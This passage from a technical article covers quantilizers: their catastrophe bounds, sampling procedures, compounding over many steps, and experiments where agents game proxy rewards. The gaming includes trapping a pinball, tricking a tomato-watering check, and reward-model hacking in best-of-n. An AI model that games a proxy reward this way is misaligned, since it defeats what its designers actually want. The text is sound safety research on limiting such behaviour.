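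For a known average error of k, finding q takes only a few steps. A quantilizer guarantees its expected U minus k/q. Adding the next action in the ranking pulls this guarantee towards that action's score, so the designer should keep adding actions for as long as their scores are above the current guarantee. With k = 10 in the trader example:

1. Plan 1 alone guarantees 900 − 10/0.01 = −100.
2. Plan 2 scores 60, which is higher, so it goes in. The guarantee becomes 144 − 10/0.1 = 44.
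3. Plans 3 and 4 score 40, which is lower, so the designer stops at q = 0.1.

With k = 20, the designer also includes plans 3 and 4, which raises q to 0.5 and gives a guarantee of 20.8. With k = 5, plan 1 alone guarantees 400, so the designer stops at q = 0.01 and the program crashes the market every time. That would be the right decision if the crash plan were overrated by at most 500, but it is a disaster if k leaves out the harm to everyone else in the market.

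k is easy to underestimate when the errors are rare and large. Suppose U overrates one action in 10,000 by 100,000 points and is otherwise exact, so that k is 10. A test on 1,000 new cases will miss that action about 90% of the time, and U will then look perfect. Gillen's version avoids the worst of this problem by assuming that true utility lies between 0 and 1, but the designer must then know the worst possible outcome to set the scale. Generalization bounds can also be loose, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary. Gillen cites one that limits an image classifier's error to about 16%, when its estimated true error is 1.8%.

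A value of q that gives a good guarantee on expected value can still carry an unacceptable risk. At q = 0.1, the trading program in the example crashes the market one day in ten. If the firm tolerates only a 2% chance of a crash each day, it needs q = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. A designer who can calculate q from both expected value and tolerated risk should use the larger result.

People can later ignore whatever formula they used to choose q. One commenter on Gillen's post points out that it will always be tempting to let an agent optimize a little more, and that nobody may notice the threshold until the agent has crossed it. Halving q doubles the bound, which may seem tolerable, but halving it ten times multiplies the bound by 1,024. Gillen thinks people will be slightly less tempted to change a q derived from theory than one set by hand, but concedes that they will still be tempted to bypass the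 limit on capabilities.

### Whether so limited an agent could be decisive

In her first post on quantilizers, Taylor asked how an organization with superintelligent AI could use such a conservative agent to drastically reduce existential risk, for instance by shutting down rogue AI projects. She left the question open, but wrote that knowing what capabilities this requires would help researchers see whether a conservative agent has them.

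The arithmetic of the bound gives part of the answer, because Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q limits good outcomes as well as bad ones. If D achieves the decisive result with probability s, the quantilizer achieves it with probability at most s/q. To succeed with probability r, it needs q ≤ s/r, and to keep the risk within δ, it needs q ≥ p/δ. Both are possible only if

p ≤ δ × s/r.

If we want a 50% chance of success and will tolerate a 1% risk of catastrophe, decisive successes have to be at least 50 times as common under D as catastrophes. That condition is hard to meet for a task like shutting down every rogue AI project. People almost never produce a workable plan for that, and a plan powerful enough to succeed may be about as rare as one powerful enough to do terrible damage.

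Taylor's paper suggests easing the trade-off with *targeted impact*. As MIRI describes it, the designer requires the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a specified domain. This might bring more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in risk. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement comes from, since the method seems to lead to the same algorithm as ordinary quantilizing.

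Gillen would use a quantilizer more modestly, as an assistant for alignment research that runs an experiment or solves a mathematical problem. People could use its work to find a more permanent solution. Tasks like these meet the condition much more easily. If one attempt in 200 by human researchers solves a problem, and U can recognize a solution, a 0.01-quantilizer solves it half the time with a risk of at most 100p.

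## Drawing the sample and what experiments have found

Once the designer has chosen D and q, the system has to draw an action from the top fraction. By definition, a quantilizer first ranks every action, which is easy for a trader with six plans but impossible for a language model that could write any of trillions of answers. A working system therefore has to estimate the top fraction from samples.

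### Three procedures

*Threshold sampling* estimates the score at the cut and rejects everything below it.

1. Draw m actions from D and score them with U, without carrying any of them out.
2. Set the threshold t to the score of the action that ranks qm-th from the top. For m = 100 and q = 0.1, this is the tenth-best score.
3. Draw new actions from D one at a time, and take the first that scores at least t.

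*Best-k-of-n* uses a single batch.

1. Draw n actions from D and score them.
2. Keep the k actions with the highest scores.
3. Pick one of these k at random, each with probability 1/k, and take it.

*Filtered imitation* makes the selection before training.

1. Collect demonstrations of the task and score each one with U.
2. Keep the best fraction q of them.
3. Train a model to imitate the demonstrations that remain, and let it act.

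Threshold sampling and best-k-of-n only work if U can score an action before anyone carries it out. Filtered imitation can instead use the scores the demonstrators achieved.

### Best-k-of-n keeps the bound exactly

Best-k-of-n satisfies the p/q bound exactly, with q = k/n, even though a small batch only roughly approximates the top of D. As before, c(a) is the probability that action a leads to a catastrophe.

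1. Each draw has an average c of p, so the sum of c over the whole batch averages np. If every action is either certain to cause a catastrophe or harmless, np is the expected number of dangerous actions in the batch.
2. For a given batch, the probability of catastrophe is the sum of c over the k kept actions, divided by k.
3. That is at most the sum of c over all n actions, divided by k, because c is never negative.
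4. Averaged over all batches, the probability of catastrophe is therefore at most np/k = p/q.

For example, if p = 0.0001, a batch of 1,000 actions contains 0.1 dangerous actions on average. If we keep the best 100 and pick one at random, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.1/100 = 0.001.

The proof doesn't require the draws to be independent. A model can write one opening paragraph and continue it in ten ways, as long as each complete answer, taken alone, has the distribution D. If a system instead reads the score of its first plan and revises the plan to score higher, the revised plan comes from a different distribution, and its probability of catastrophe may be much higher than p. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, restrict their results on a related method in a similar way. They suspect that searches that repeatedly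 steer towards high scores amplify errors more.

A small batch lowers the expected score but does not weaken the bound. The table gives the expected score for q = 0.1 when scores under D are normally distributed. The worst-case risk is 10p in every row.

| Procedure | Expected score above D's average (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Best 1 of 10 | 1.54 |
| Best 2 of 20, one at random | 1.64 |
| Best 10 of 100, one at random | 1.73 |
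| Exact 0.1-quantilizer | 1.75 |

### Threshold sampling depends on the fraction it really keeps

Let r be the fraction of D that scores at least t. Threshold sampling is then an r-quantilizer, so its risk is at most p/r. The designer intended r to equal q, but t is estimated from a sample and may be too high.

With m = 100 and q = 0.1, there is a 2.8% chance that r is below 0.05, which would raise the bound from 10p to more than 20p. If q is 0.01 instead, the threshold is the best score in the sample, and there is a 39% chance that r is less than half of q.

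We can also average over the possible samples. If the threshold is the k-th best of m scores and no scores tie, r follows a beta distribution with parameters k and m − k + 1, and the average of 1/r is m/(k − 1). For the tenth-best of 100, the average bound is 11.1p. Using the eleventh-best instead makes it exactly 10p, and in general rank qm + 1 gives an average bound of p/q. This correction works on average over many thresholds, so a firm that sets one threshold and uses it for a year could have a bound above 10p for that whole year.

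The firm can check this by counting how many later draws pass. If one draw in 50 reaches the threshold instead of one in ten, the bound is 50p. The pass rate can fall like this without sampling error when conditions change. Suppose the firm sets its threshold in a calm market, and then prices fall and few ordinary plans can reach the old profit target. The program keeps drawing until it finds one that does, so it selects most strongly on the days when a mistake would be most dangerous. Setting a new threshold for each situation avoids this.

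### The cost in samples

Threshold sampling needs an average of 1/r draws per action, in addition to the m draws that set the threshold. That is about 10 draws for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01, but with q = 0.01 about one decision in 20 takes 300 draws or more. A designer who can't wait that long can stop after a fixed number of draws and use one fresh, unfiltered draw from D. The p/r bound still holds, because this fallback takes each action with the same probability as D.

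Best-k-of-n always requires k/q draws, which is at least 1/q. For the Sudoku puzzle that one sample in a million solves, setting q to two in a million requires at least half a million draws per attempt.

Filtered imitation needs only one draw per decision once the model is trained. Quantilizing an imitator multiplies its error ε by 1/q, which gives the bound (p + ε)/q. Filtered imitation selects the demonstrations before training, so selection doesn't multiply the model's error. The bound is then p/q + ε′, where ε′ is the total variation distance between the trained model and the distribution of the kept demonstrations. If both errors are 0.001 and q = 0.01, the error adds 0.1 percentage points to the bound instead of 10. But the filtered model has only a hundredth of the data to learn from, so ε′ will usually be larger than ε.

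### Best-of-n

The simplest version of best-k-of-n is *best-of-n*, which keeps only the top action (k = 1). Its probability of catastrophe is at most np. If the dangerous actions score highest, a catastrophe occurs whenever the batch contains at least one of them, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001 and n = 10, this is 0.09996%, so the bound of 0.1% is almost exact.

Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer have the same worst case, but best-of-10 scores 1.54 standard deviations above average, while the quantilizer scores 1.75. If a rare action scores higher than a fraction u of D, best-of-10 takes it 10 × u⁹ times as often as D does. This factor reaches its maximum of ten only for the top action, and falls to 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. As a result, 35% of best-of-10's choices come from outside the top tenth. An exact quantilizer could match its score with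 q ≈ 0.154 and a worst case of only 6.5p.

Best-of-10 can multiply the risk of a catastrophe as much as the 0.1-quantilizer can, but measures that average over actions don't show this. The KL divergence of best-of-10 from D is ln 10 − 0.9, or about 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the 0.1-quantilizer, so best-of-10 seems more cautious by that measure. It is safer only if the dangerous actions rank somewhere below the very top.

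Best-of-n also ties the amount of computing to the strength of selection, and each extra draw adds another p to the bound. With threshold sampling, or with a fixed ratio k/n, extra draws bring the sampler closer to an exact quantilizer without changing the intended bound.

### Carey's experiments

In 2019, Carey tested filtered imitation on three altered versions of standard test environments. In each, the agent received a proxy score, and a separate true score measured what the designer wanted.

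| Environment | Proxy score | True score | What the proxy-trained agent did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley between two hills | Distance to the right at each step | Minus one point per step until the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated robot that hops | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
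| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely | 380 |

Carey played the Mountain Car demonstrations by hand. He and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper demonstrations over about four hours. Their separate counts, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 100 fewer than the stated total. The pinball games came from a public dataset of people playing Atari games.

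For each environment, Carey compared an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy, an imitator trained on all the demonstrations, and several quantilizers trained on the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. The paper's text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

The quantilizers got a higher true score than the proxy-trained agent in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The results therefore only partly support the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines.

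Hopper suits the method because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so selecting for lean selected better runs. The proxy-trained agent leaned much further than any person had, and at that point the connection no longer held. In Mountain Car, a player who lingers on the right-hand hill can score higher on the proxy but finish later, which may be why selecting on the proxy made the agent worse.

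The pinball result is more surprising. Pinball is the only one of the three where Carey's theorem gives quantilizing a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. But the guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, whose expected proxy score cannot fall as q shrinks. Carey found no clear trend in the proxy score for pinball, so the networks evidently didn't reproduce the play they were trained to imitate. One reason may be a lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

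The successful Hopper agent also departed from the theory because it moved each joint by the average of the movements its network predicted, instead of drawing movements at random. If half of the demonstrators push a joint forward and half pull it back, the average leaves the joint still, which none of them did. Such an agent can take actions that have zero probability under D, so the p/q bound doesn't apply to it.

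### Corrupted rewards on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies a quantilizer that samples from states instead of demonstrations, with a uniform base distribution. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction b of the states is corrupt, with a true reward that may be zero. If high rewards are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states passes the threshold, the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most b/(1 − δ). This is the p/q bound again, with b in place of p and 1 − δ in place of q. The agent's expected true reward is then at least

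δ × (1 − b/(1 − δ)),

which is highest at δ = 1 − √b, where it equals (1 − √b)². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward. An agent that simply maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of it.

The paper tested this in the grid experiment described earlier, where one of the 25 tiles was corrupt and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, mostly takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Its softmax version chooses more randomly but still favours actions with high estimates.

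| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The quantilizers did better in every row, though individual runs varied widely because each agent settled either on a good tile or on the corrupt one. Softmax helped little, so randomness alone isn't enough. The paper gives an example in which nearly every action leads to the corrupt state, so an agent that chooses actions at random usually ends up there. The quantilizer chooses among states instead, so the number of routes to each state doesn't affect its choice.

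The differences between the thresholds are harder to explain, because all three admit the same tiles. The good tiles (0.9) and the corrupt one (which shows 1) pass every threshold, while the empty tiles (0.1) pass none. A random pick among the admitted tiles would earn 0.45 on average with one good tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four good tiles are close to this, but with one good tile the agents with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 earned far less. That gap must come from how the agent was implemented, not from the threshold rule.

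Most tasks don't let an agent stay in one rewarding state, so the paper also considers sampling from policies. Choosing uniformly among the high-scoring policies can fail, because hundreds of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The paper proposes choosing among policies that get their reward from different states, but calls this definition impractical because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy.

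### Best-of-n in language models

Recent evidence comes mostly from best-of-n, which developers use widely with language models, taking a reward model's score as U.

A larger n makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also more likely to contain a bad answer with an inflated score. The general form of Taylor's theorem limits the second effect when the cost is the reward model's squared error. If the model's root-mean-square error under D is ε, the expected squared error of the chosen answer is at most n × ε², so the expected error is at most √n × ε. Huang and colleagues bound the total shortfall from a good policy by the sum of two such terms, one that falls roughly as 1/n and one that grows as √n. They also prove that in some cases the shortfall grows at about that rate.

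They then tested best-of-n on school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the base. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model at n = 8,192, with uncertainties of about one point. The last column is for their corrected method, which uses the chi-squared penalty.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-8,192 | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
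| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the smallest reward model, accuracy first rose with n and then fell below that of a single answer. With the two largest, best-of-n did as well as the corrected method even at this extreme n. On two other sets of questions, many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were simply right or wrong, since their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal in that case.

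The corrected method sets the strength of selection separately from the number of samples, so drawing more samples doesn't weaken its guarantee. Threshold sampling has the same advantage.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study two other ways to soften best-of-n.

- *Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(λU). If scores lie between 0 and 1, it takes no answer more than e^λ times as often as D does, however large n is. With λ = 2, the bound on catastrophe is about 7.4p.
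- *Best-of-Poisson* picks n at random, as 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and then applies best-of-n. Its bound is (μ + 1)p. It also comes very close to the rule that is optimal under a KL penalty.

An algorithm called HedgeTune chooses λ, μ or n. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and solves for the setting at which true quality stops improving. The true scores may come from a reward model that takes too much compute to use every day.

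One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that was wrong only for the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. A second test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. In some of those runs, true quality rose and then fell as n increased, and tuning found the peak. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was to use the base model unchanged.

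HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality, as a function of n, has at most one turning point. This holds if quality has at most one peak as the proxy score rises, but Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, and it fails for some of those. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their proxy score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then has an expected quality of 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000. A designer who sees quality improve over the tested range of n therefore can't be sure that it will keep improving beyond it.

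For a quantilizer, tuning of this kind helps with average quality but not with rare disasters, because the calibration set will usually contain none.

### Unsafe answers and the catastrophe bound

Wachi and colleagues come closest to measuring how selection changes the probability of a bad event. For each of 714 harmful requests, they sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. A safety filter, Llama Guard, removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model picked the best remaining answer. A separate classifier then checked whether that answer was unsafe.

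As n increased from 1 to 256, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with the Beaver reward model but fell to 6.8% with Skywork. The sampled answers and the filter were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. Skywork tended to score unsafe answers lower, so stronger selection removed more of them. A more cautious selection method gave 8.7% with Skywork, which is worse than plain best-of-n.

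Neither result tests the np bound, because with p = 9.1% the bound exceeds 1 from n = 11 and is about 23 at n = 256. The small change in the average also reflects differences between prompts. If a model answers some prompts unsafely every time and others never, selecting among its answers doesn't change the share that are unsafe. In a toy problem with a single kind of prompt, Wachi and colleagues made 1% of answers unsafe but acceptable to the filter, with widely varying scores. The share of chosen answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192.

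No published experiment seems to have tested the catastrophe bound, for a quantilizer or for best-of-n, on an event rare enough for the bound to be meaningful. A test on stored answers would reveal little, because the bound holds there by arithmetic. If a researcher divides 100,000 answers, 100 of them dangerous, into 10,000 batches of ten, best-of-10 can choose at most 100 dangerous answers. That is 1% of its choices, exactly ten times the base rate of 0.1%. The bound could fail only if the answers in use came from a different distribution than the answers in the test, or did more harm. An informative experiment would estimate p under test conditions, let the sampler act under new ones, and count the bad events there.

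## Many decisions in a row

A trading program that quantilizes every morning with q = 0.5 is at most twice as likely to make any given trade as the firm's traders would be in the same situation. Its risk over a year can still be more than twice theirs, because the p/q bound covers only one draw and a long task can take thousands.

### How the probability ratio compounds

The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given everything that came before. The market's responses enter this product too, but they have the same probabilities whoever places the orders, so they cancel when we compare the program with the traders. Each step that the program quantilizes separately can multiply the ratio by 1/q. Over T steps, the program can therefore follow a particular sequence up to

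(1/q)^T

times as often as the traders do. For q = 0.5 and 100 days, this is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Let P be the probability that a whole run by the traders ends in catastrophe. The limit for the program is then 10³⁰ × P, and P would have to be below about 10⁻³² to bring this under 1%.

A program can reach the full ratio. Suppose the traders either buy or sell one particular share each day, with equal probability. The better-scoring action then makes up the whole top half, so a 0.5-quantilizer takes it every time. The program makes the same trades as a maximizer choosing between the same two actions, and the traders would produce that exact sequence once in 10³⁰ runs.

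To keep the combined ratio for all 100 days at ten, the program would need q = 0.977 each day, which discards only the worst 2.3% of plans.

### Tokens and whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time, so its designer can apply a quantilizer to each token or to whole answers. Suppose a harmful answer is 20 tokens long, and at each point the model gives the next harmful token a 50% chance. The model writes this answer about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that selects among whole answers with q = 0.5 writes it at most twice in a million attempts. If the designer instead applies the same q to each token, and U ranks the harmful token first every time, the quantilizer writes the harmful answer on every attempt.

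Selecting among whole answers restores the bound only if one answer completes the task. Laidlaw and colleagues describe standard RLHF as essentially a one-decision problem, in which limiting actions is equivalent to limiting the situations reached. They expected the two limits to differ once developers trained agents to use tools or hold conversations over many turns. In a conversation with 50 answers, selecting each answer separately with q = 0.5 can make a given conversation up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

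### Taylor's two games

Taylor pointed out the problem in her first post on quantilizers, using two identical games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8.

A player who quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers from the top eighth, between 0.875 and 1, so the pair always lies in a square that holds 1/64 of all possible pairs. A player who quantilizes the two games jointly picks from the best eighth of pairs, those with a sum of at least 1.5.

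| Method | Pairs it can choose | Average total score | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | All | 1 | 1 |
| Joint, q = 1/8 | Sum of at least 1.5 | 1.67 | 8 |
| Separate, q = 1/8 | Both numbers at least 0.875 | 1.875 | 64 |

If all the harm comes from pairs in the small square, quantilizing the decisions separately multiplies the expected harm by 64. Quantilizing them jointly multiplies it by only 8, because the joint player lands in the square one time in eight.

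Separate quantilizing scores higher here because it selects more strongly. To keep the ratio at 8, a player who treats the games separately would need q ≈ 0.35 in each and would average a total of 1.65. The joint player averages slightly more because a high number in one game can make up for an ordinary number in the other.

### When harm adds up

The 64-fold increase can occur only if the harm depends on both numbers together. If the harm from each number doesn't depend on the other, quantilizing them separately is much safer. Let h be the highest expected harm of an action drawn from D in any situation the agent may reach.

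1. In each step, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most h/q, by the general form of Taylor's theorem.
2. If the total harm is the sum of the harms of the steps, the expected total over T steps is at most Th/q.

In Taylor's version, the games are independent, and the expected total is at most 1/q times the expected total under D for any number of steps.

The same argument works for catastrophes if each one has its cause in a single step. Let p be an upper limit on the probability that an action drawn from D causes a catastrophe, whatever situation the agent is in. Each step then carries a risk of at most p/q. The probability of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of these risks, so

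P(catastrophe in T steps) ≤ Tp/q.

For p = one in a million and q = 0.1, the limit is 0.25% over 250 trading days and 10% over 10,000. A firm that tolerates a total risk δ needs q ≥ Tp/δ. If δ = 1%, q must be at least 0.025 for one year and 0.25 for ten years. For 10,000 days, about 40 years, the minimum is 1, so the program can only copy the traders.

The steps don't have to be independent, but p has to hold in every situation the agent reaches, including those the demonstrators rarely see. In the insulin simulation described earlier, for example, a series of slightly low doses can leave the patient in a state where even the dose a careful doctor would normally give is too small. A value of p measured on patients in good condition would understate the risk of every later step.

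### A program spelled out in trades

Taylor also constructed a case in which no single step does harm. A stock-trading system buys or sells one Google share every minute, and D gives each action a probability of 50%. Another computer records every purchase in a file as a 0 and every sale as a 1, then runs the file as a program after a million trades.

Now suppose the system sells exactly at the minutes that match the 1s in the source code of a dangerous superintelligent AI, and the other computer then runs that AI. If the code is 100,000 bits long, random trading would produce it with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³. Yet each trade was at most twice as likely as under D, so assuming that harm adds up across trades would wrongly imply that the system is only twice as harmful as random trading.

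Taylor notes that separate quantilizing wouldn't lead to this outcome. Ranking trades by profit doesn't reward matching the code. But a saboteur who wrote U could make a 0.5-quantilizer spell out the whole program, whereas in a single draw the saboteur could at most double the probability of a catastrophe.

Less exotic harms can build up in the same way. Suppose the firm buys or sells 1% of a company's shares each day, and harm occurs only if it owns at least 60% of the company after 100 days. The traders buy and sell with equal probability, so they reach 60% in about one of every 1.8 billion runs. If buying scores higher than selling every day, a 0.5-quantilizer always buys and reaches 60% in every run. The traders' records would support the assumption that no trade does harm beyond its own day, because purchases and sales nearly cancel under D, but the quantilizer makes that assumption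 false by always buying.

Taylor thought quantilizing each decision separately is usually not dangerous. She asked whether some condition on harm could allow it while ruling out cases like the one with the hidden program.

### Harm that depends on the state

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, and an earlier post, covers tasks in which one step affects the next but harm still adds up over time. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, a standard model with four parts:

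- states, such as the firm's current holdings and the market's prices;
- actions available in each state;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action;
- rewards, which in Kosoy's version depend on the state.

A *reference policy* replaces D. Steps are weighted by *geometric discounting*, so each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before it. A policy's *state visits* are the share of this discounted time that the agent spends in each state.

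Each state also has an unknown penalty of zero or more, and the reference policy's average penalty is at most 1. An adversary who knows the agent's policy chooses the penalties. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case, which is the one that maximizes

expected reward − η × (largest ratio of the policy's state visits to the reference policy's).

The number η sets the weight of the penalties. If η equals the average amount by which the reward exceeds the true reward of states under the reference policy, the penalized reward is a lower limit on the true reward the agent will get.

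As in Taylor's game, the adversary does the most damage by putting the whole penalty where the ratio is largest. If the agent enters a state that the reference policy never enters, the adversary can make the penalty there arbitrarily large.

### Why limits on visits differ from limits on actions

Suppose a firm is either within its normal limits or overextended. On a normal day, its traders take out a large loan with probability 1%. On an overextended day, they repay it with probability 50%. In the long run, the firm is overextended on about 2% of days (0.01/(0.01 + 0.5)). It earns 10 on a normal day and 60 on an overextended one.

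A program that quantilizes each choice with q = 0.5 borrows on 2% of normal days and never repays, because the top half of the base distribution then consists entirely of keeping the loan. It soon becomes overextended and stays that way. In the long run, it is overextended 51 times as often as the traders, even though it at most doubles the probability of each choice.

A designer could instead cap the ratio of state visits at five, which would allow the program to be overextended on at most 9.8% of days. The program can meet this limit by borrowing as often as the traders do and repaying with a 9.2% probability each day, and its average profit then rises from 11.0 to 14.9. (Kosoy describes capping the expected harm as almost equivalent to subtracting it.)

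This policy has to be random. A program that always took the same action in the same state would be overextended on 0%, 50% or 100% of days in the long run. Only a program that is overextended on 0% of days stays within the cap, and it earns less than the traders do.

Kosoy notes that the best policy in this setting sometimes has to be random, whereas an ordinary maximizer in such a process never needs randomness. Under geometric discounting, though, at least one of the best policies is always *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and not on the time or the agent's past.

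Kosoy also shows how to compute an exact solution with a linear program, which maximizes a quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, and the value v that the policy guarantees. The computation takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size.

1. The shares can't be negative, and they add up to 1.
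2. The visits to each state must match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from other states.
3. States that the reference policy never visits get a share of zero.
4. For every other state, v can't exceed the expected reward minus η times the ratio of visits to that state.
5. Maximize v. In each state, the agent then takes each action in proportion to its share.

The fourth constraint covers every possible adversary, because a penalty spread over several states is a mixture of penalties on single states.

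The result answers part of Taylor's question, since it lets the agent make a separate random choice at every step while limiting the harm from reaching bad states. But the state must include everything that harm depends on. In the stock-trading example, that includes the recorded file, which can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and no computer could solve a linear program of that size. The agent must also know in advance the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state. Kosoy left unknown and partly hidden environments to future work.

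### Later work on state visits

Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence to limit the average ratio of state visits, whereas Kosoy limits the largest ratio. They also prove that limits on the choice of actions alone can almost never guarantee an improvement in true reward over many steps.

In a pandemic simulation, the policies set the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward left out political costs. The base policy had a true reward of −12.26. Policies trained on the proxy with a KL penalty on each choice of action had a median true reward of −12.20, almost the same as the base policy's. When the KL penalty applied to the states reached instead, the median was −10.24. That improvement is about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained directly on the true reward, which reached −2.65.

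*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. It compares three policies in small grid games: a safe policy used as the reference, a policy that exploits the proxy, and a policy trained on the true reward. It tests whether any strength of penalty on state visits would rank the true-reward policy first.

There may be no penalty strength that makes the good policy score highest. Suppose the safe policy has a proxy score of 50, the good policy 60 and the hacking policy 100, and that the good policy is at a distance of 2 from the safe policy and the hacking policy at a distance of 4. The good policy beats the hacking policy only if the penalty per unit of distance is above 20, but it beats the safe policy only if the penalty is below 5.

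The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which at least one strength worked. The distance is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The *ε-greedy* agents usually take the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The *soft-Q* agents choose at random but favour actions with high estimates.

| Game | Soft-Q | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 60% |
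| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 30% |
| Rocks & Diamonds | 0% | 0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with a tomato-watering game, in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. A penalty on visits raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. One possible reason for the difference is that the table compares only three finished policies, while an optimizer can look for a better one between them. The reference policies may also matter. A cap on the largest ratio would have a similar weakness, because it can't favour a good strategy over a harmful one that scores higher and is equally common under the reference policy.

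The ratio is also hard to measure. Liu and colleagues count visits in sampled runs when the environment has few states, and otherwise train a network to estimate the ratio. If the reference policy enters a dangerous state once in a million steps, a sample of 10,000 steps will almost certainly contain no visit to it, so counting gives no usable ratio.

### Quantilizing whole policies

A designer can avoid compounding by making a single draw that settles the whole task. The action is then a complete policy, as in Carey's analysis, and the original bound applies with P in place of p:

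P(catastrophe) ≤ P/q.

When a quantilizer chooses a whole policy at once, its bound covers harm from any combination of steps, including a series of trades that together spell out a program. If an imitator makes a random choice at each step, the designer can turn it into a distribution over policies by fixing its random numbers in advance.

1. Draw a list of random numbers that settles what the imitator would do in every situation. The imitator and the list together form one policy.
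2. Repeat this until there are n policies.
3. Run each policy many times in a simulator and average its scores.
4. Keep the best k, pick one at random and follow it to the end.

This is best-k-of-n, so the risk is at most nP/k. Simulator errors change only the ranking, so they can't weaken the bound. But the agent can't repeat the selection halfway through the task, because that would be a second draw with its own factor of n/k.

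The grid agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also reduces a long task to one draw, by picking a state and staying there. Its guarantee covers long-run average reward, so what happens during exploration doesn't affect it. But the agent visits the corrupt states while exploring, which would be unacceptable if one of them were an irreversible catastrophe.

### Selecting runs that were merely lucky

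The designer has to rank policies by their expected scores, and can't just keep the runs that turned out best. Suppose the market rises on half of all days, and every plan makes a good profit on those days. On the other days the market falls, and only a reckless trade makes as much. The traders try that trade on one falling day in 1,000.

The best half of the traders' days are almost all rising days, and the rest are the few falling days with a reckless trade. A program that imitates these days learns to make the reckless trade on every falling day. It therefore makes the trade on half of all days, 1,000 times as often as the traders, although a q of about 0.5 is supposed to limit it to about twice as often.

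Filtered imitation, the method in Carey's experiments, has this problem whenever luck affects the scores. The kept days contain few reckless trades, but the program can't reproduce their good luck. If the designer instead ranks policies by their average score over rising and falling markets, a policy that makes the reckless trade on every falling day becomes at most twice as likely.

### What the whole-policy bound costs

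The stronger guarantee also weakens selection. Suppose the traders' daily profits are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of $30,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. Over 100 days, the total has a mean of $3 million and a standard deviation of only $200,000, because good and bad days largely cancel out.

| Method | Average profit over 100 days | Largest probability ratio for the whole run |
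|---|---|---|
| Copy the traders | 3,000 | 1 |
| Quantilize each day, q = 0.977 | 3,111 | 10 |
| Quantilize the whole run, q = 0.1 | 3,351 | 10 |
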